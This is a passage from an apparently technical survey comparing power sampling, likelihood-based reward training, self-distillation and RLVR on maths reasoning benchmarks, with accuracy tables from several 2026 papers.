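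Other models learned less from distillation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6% with power sampling and 66.1% after distillation at low temperature, while Phi-3.5-mini scored 51.3% and 45.7% respectively. As a check, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights. Its responses became more likely, but none were correct.

Distillation soon saves more computation than it uses. If solutions to the training problems are about as long as those in Karan and Du's experiment, generating 500 power samples takes as many tokens as about 4,400 ordinary responses. Each later query saves the tokens of nearly eight ordinary responses, so by the first section's formula the break-even point is about 560 queries. This estimate leaves out the fine-tuning itself, which took less than an hour on one GPU, while drawing the power samples took more than a day.

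### Likelihood as a reward, against correctness

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares rewarding correct final answers with rewarding the base model's log-probability of the response, using the same reinforcement learning setup. The paper also tests power sampling without training. It reports the accuracy of the base model's majority vote, so readers can see whether single answers exceed it.

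| Accuracy (%) | Base, one answer | Base, vote over 16 | Power sampling | Likelihood reward, best → final | Correctness reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 → 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 25.2 → 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 40.9 → 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 12.2 → 0.4 | 19.2 |
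| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 35.4 → 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 28.5 → 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 13.6 → 4.9 | 16.6 |

Single answers from models trained with correctness rewards beat the base model's vote in six rows and tied it in one, although the margin on each of the three competitions was only about one problem. On MATH-500 and Minerva, searching for likely responses was often competitive. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, beam search, which keeps the four most likely partial responses as it generates text, scored 69.2%, higher than the model trained on correctness. On the harder competition problems, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling.

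Some of power sampling's poor results on the competitions may come from the implementation, though. With $\alpha=1$, the sampler should behave exactly like the base model, but it scored lower in all seven rows, by as much as 11.6 points.

Training on likelihood improved most scores at first but collapsed in every case. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so a very short response can be likelier than any complete solution, and a model can earn a high reward by writing almost nothing. The reward kept rising as responses got shorter and accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective itself. This differs from the collapse described in the section on majority-vote training, where models earned full reward by agreeing on one answer.

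Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by making every response the same length during training, whether or not the model had tried to stop. This raised the final model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 19.6% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.9% to 44.5% for Llama, so the bias towards short responses accounts for most of the collapse. Correctness rewards still did better under the same condition, with 65.8% for Qwen and 50.6% for Llama.

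### What the samplers actually do

Karan and Du's power samples averaged 679 tokens, more than the base model's 600, which is surprising if the likeliest responses are so short. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers never get close to the power distribution. At high values of $\alpha$, the Markov chain accepts almost only likelier text and gets stuck near the first good solution it finds. In their test of *Power-SMC* with 64 parallel attempts, a few attempts soon carried nearly all the weight, and only six distinct beginnings were left by the end.

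If so, the samplers are really searching for likely text, and a simpler search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues extended 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. They also trained a model to match the power distribution directly, using a method they call Power-RLOO. The reward is the base model's log-probability. Because the trained model always samples at temperature $1/\alpha$, it only has to learn the adjustment for future continuations that low temperature misses.

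| MATH-500 / GPQA-Diamond (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| *Power-SMC* | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Keep and copy the likeliest | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH-500, keeping and copying the most likely attempts gave nearly all of *Power-SMC*'s gain. On GPQA-Diamond, this method did worse than low-temperature sampling, and *Power-SMC* itself had little or no advantage. Power-RLOO, which came closer to the power distribution, had the best scores for one model, fell behind *Power-SMC* on mathematics for another, and collapsed to very short responses for the third. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so even the largest gain over low-temperature sampling is about 12 more correct answers.

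Power self-distillation probably avoided that collapse because its training data came from the imperfect sampler. A search that starts from an ordinary solution and makes a few rewrites is unlikely to find the extremely short responses that the power distribution favours. The student therefore learned the results of a limited search for likely solutions, which seem more useful than the distribution the search was meant to approximate.

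With mild sharpening ($\alpha=1.5$), Power-RLOO raised pass@*k* at large *k* for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while stronger sharpening lowered it. Talwar and colleagues suggest that mild sharpening brings out solutions the base model rarely samples.

### Is RLVR only sharpening?

The pass@*k* studies in an earlier section found that much of what RLVR does is sharpening, if sharpening just means concentrating probability on solutions the base model could already produce. But the claim that power sampling reproduces RLVR also requires that the base model's likelihood can stand in for a checker.

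In the example with X and Y, power sampling with $\alpha=4$ gives Y 96% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Training on gold rewards with a penalty weight of 0.5 raises X from 0.50 to 0.88 if X is correct, or Y from 0.20 to 0.65 if Y is correct. The two methods give similar results only where correct responses also tend to be more likely. Huang and colleagues' experiments and Tomihari and Sato's covariance formula explain why favouring likely responses is often enough on moderately difficult problems. The collapses that Mittal and colleagues and Talwar and colleagues observed show that it fails when training takes it far enough. "Mere sharpening" is therefore a poor description of RLVR, even where the base model could already produce all the solutions that RLVR favours.

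*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested the claim on Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, power sampling had no consistent advantage over greedy decoding. It also struggled with long responses there, leaving 22% without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. The GRPO model's AIME responses were twice as long as the base model's, whereas a preference for likely sequences would have made them shorter.

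The base model then wrote the responses, but the GRPO model's preferred token was used wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. Part of the gain came from the opening word, since making the base model start with "Alright", as the GRPO model usually does, was enough to reach 13.2%.

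The later choices mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's top-ranked token at the later positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Lowering the temperature can't supply the missing tokens, because it never changes which token the model ranks first.
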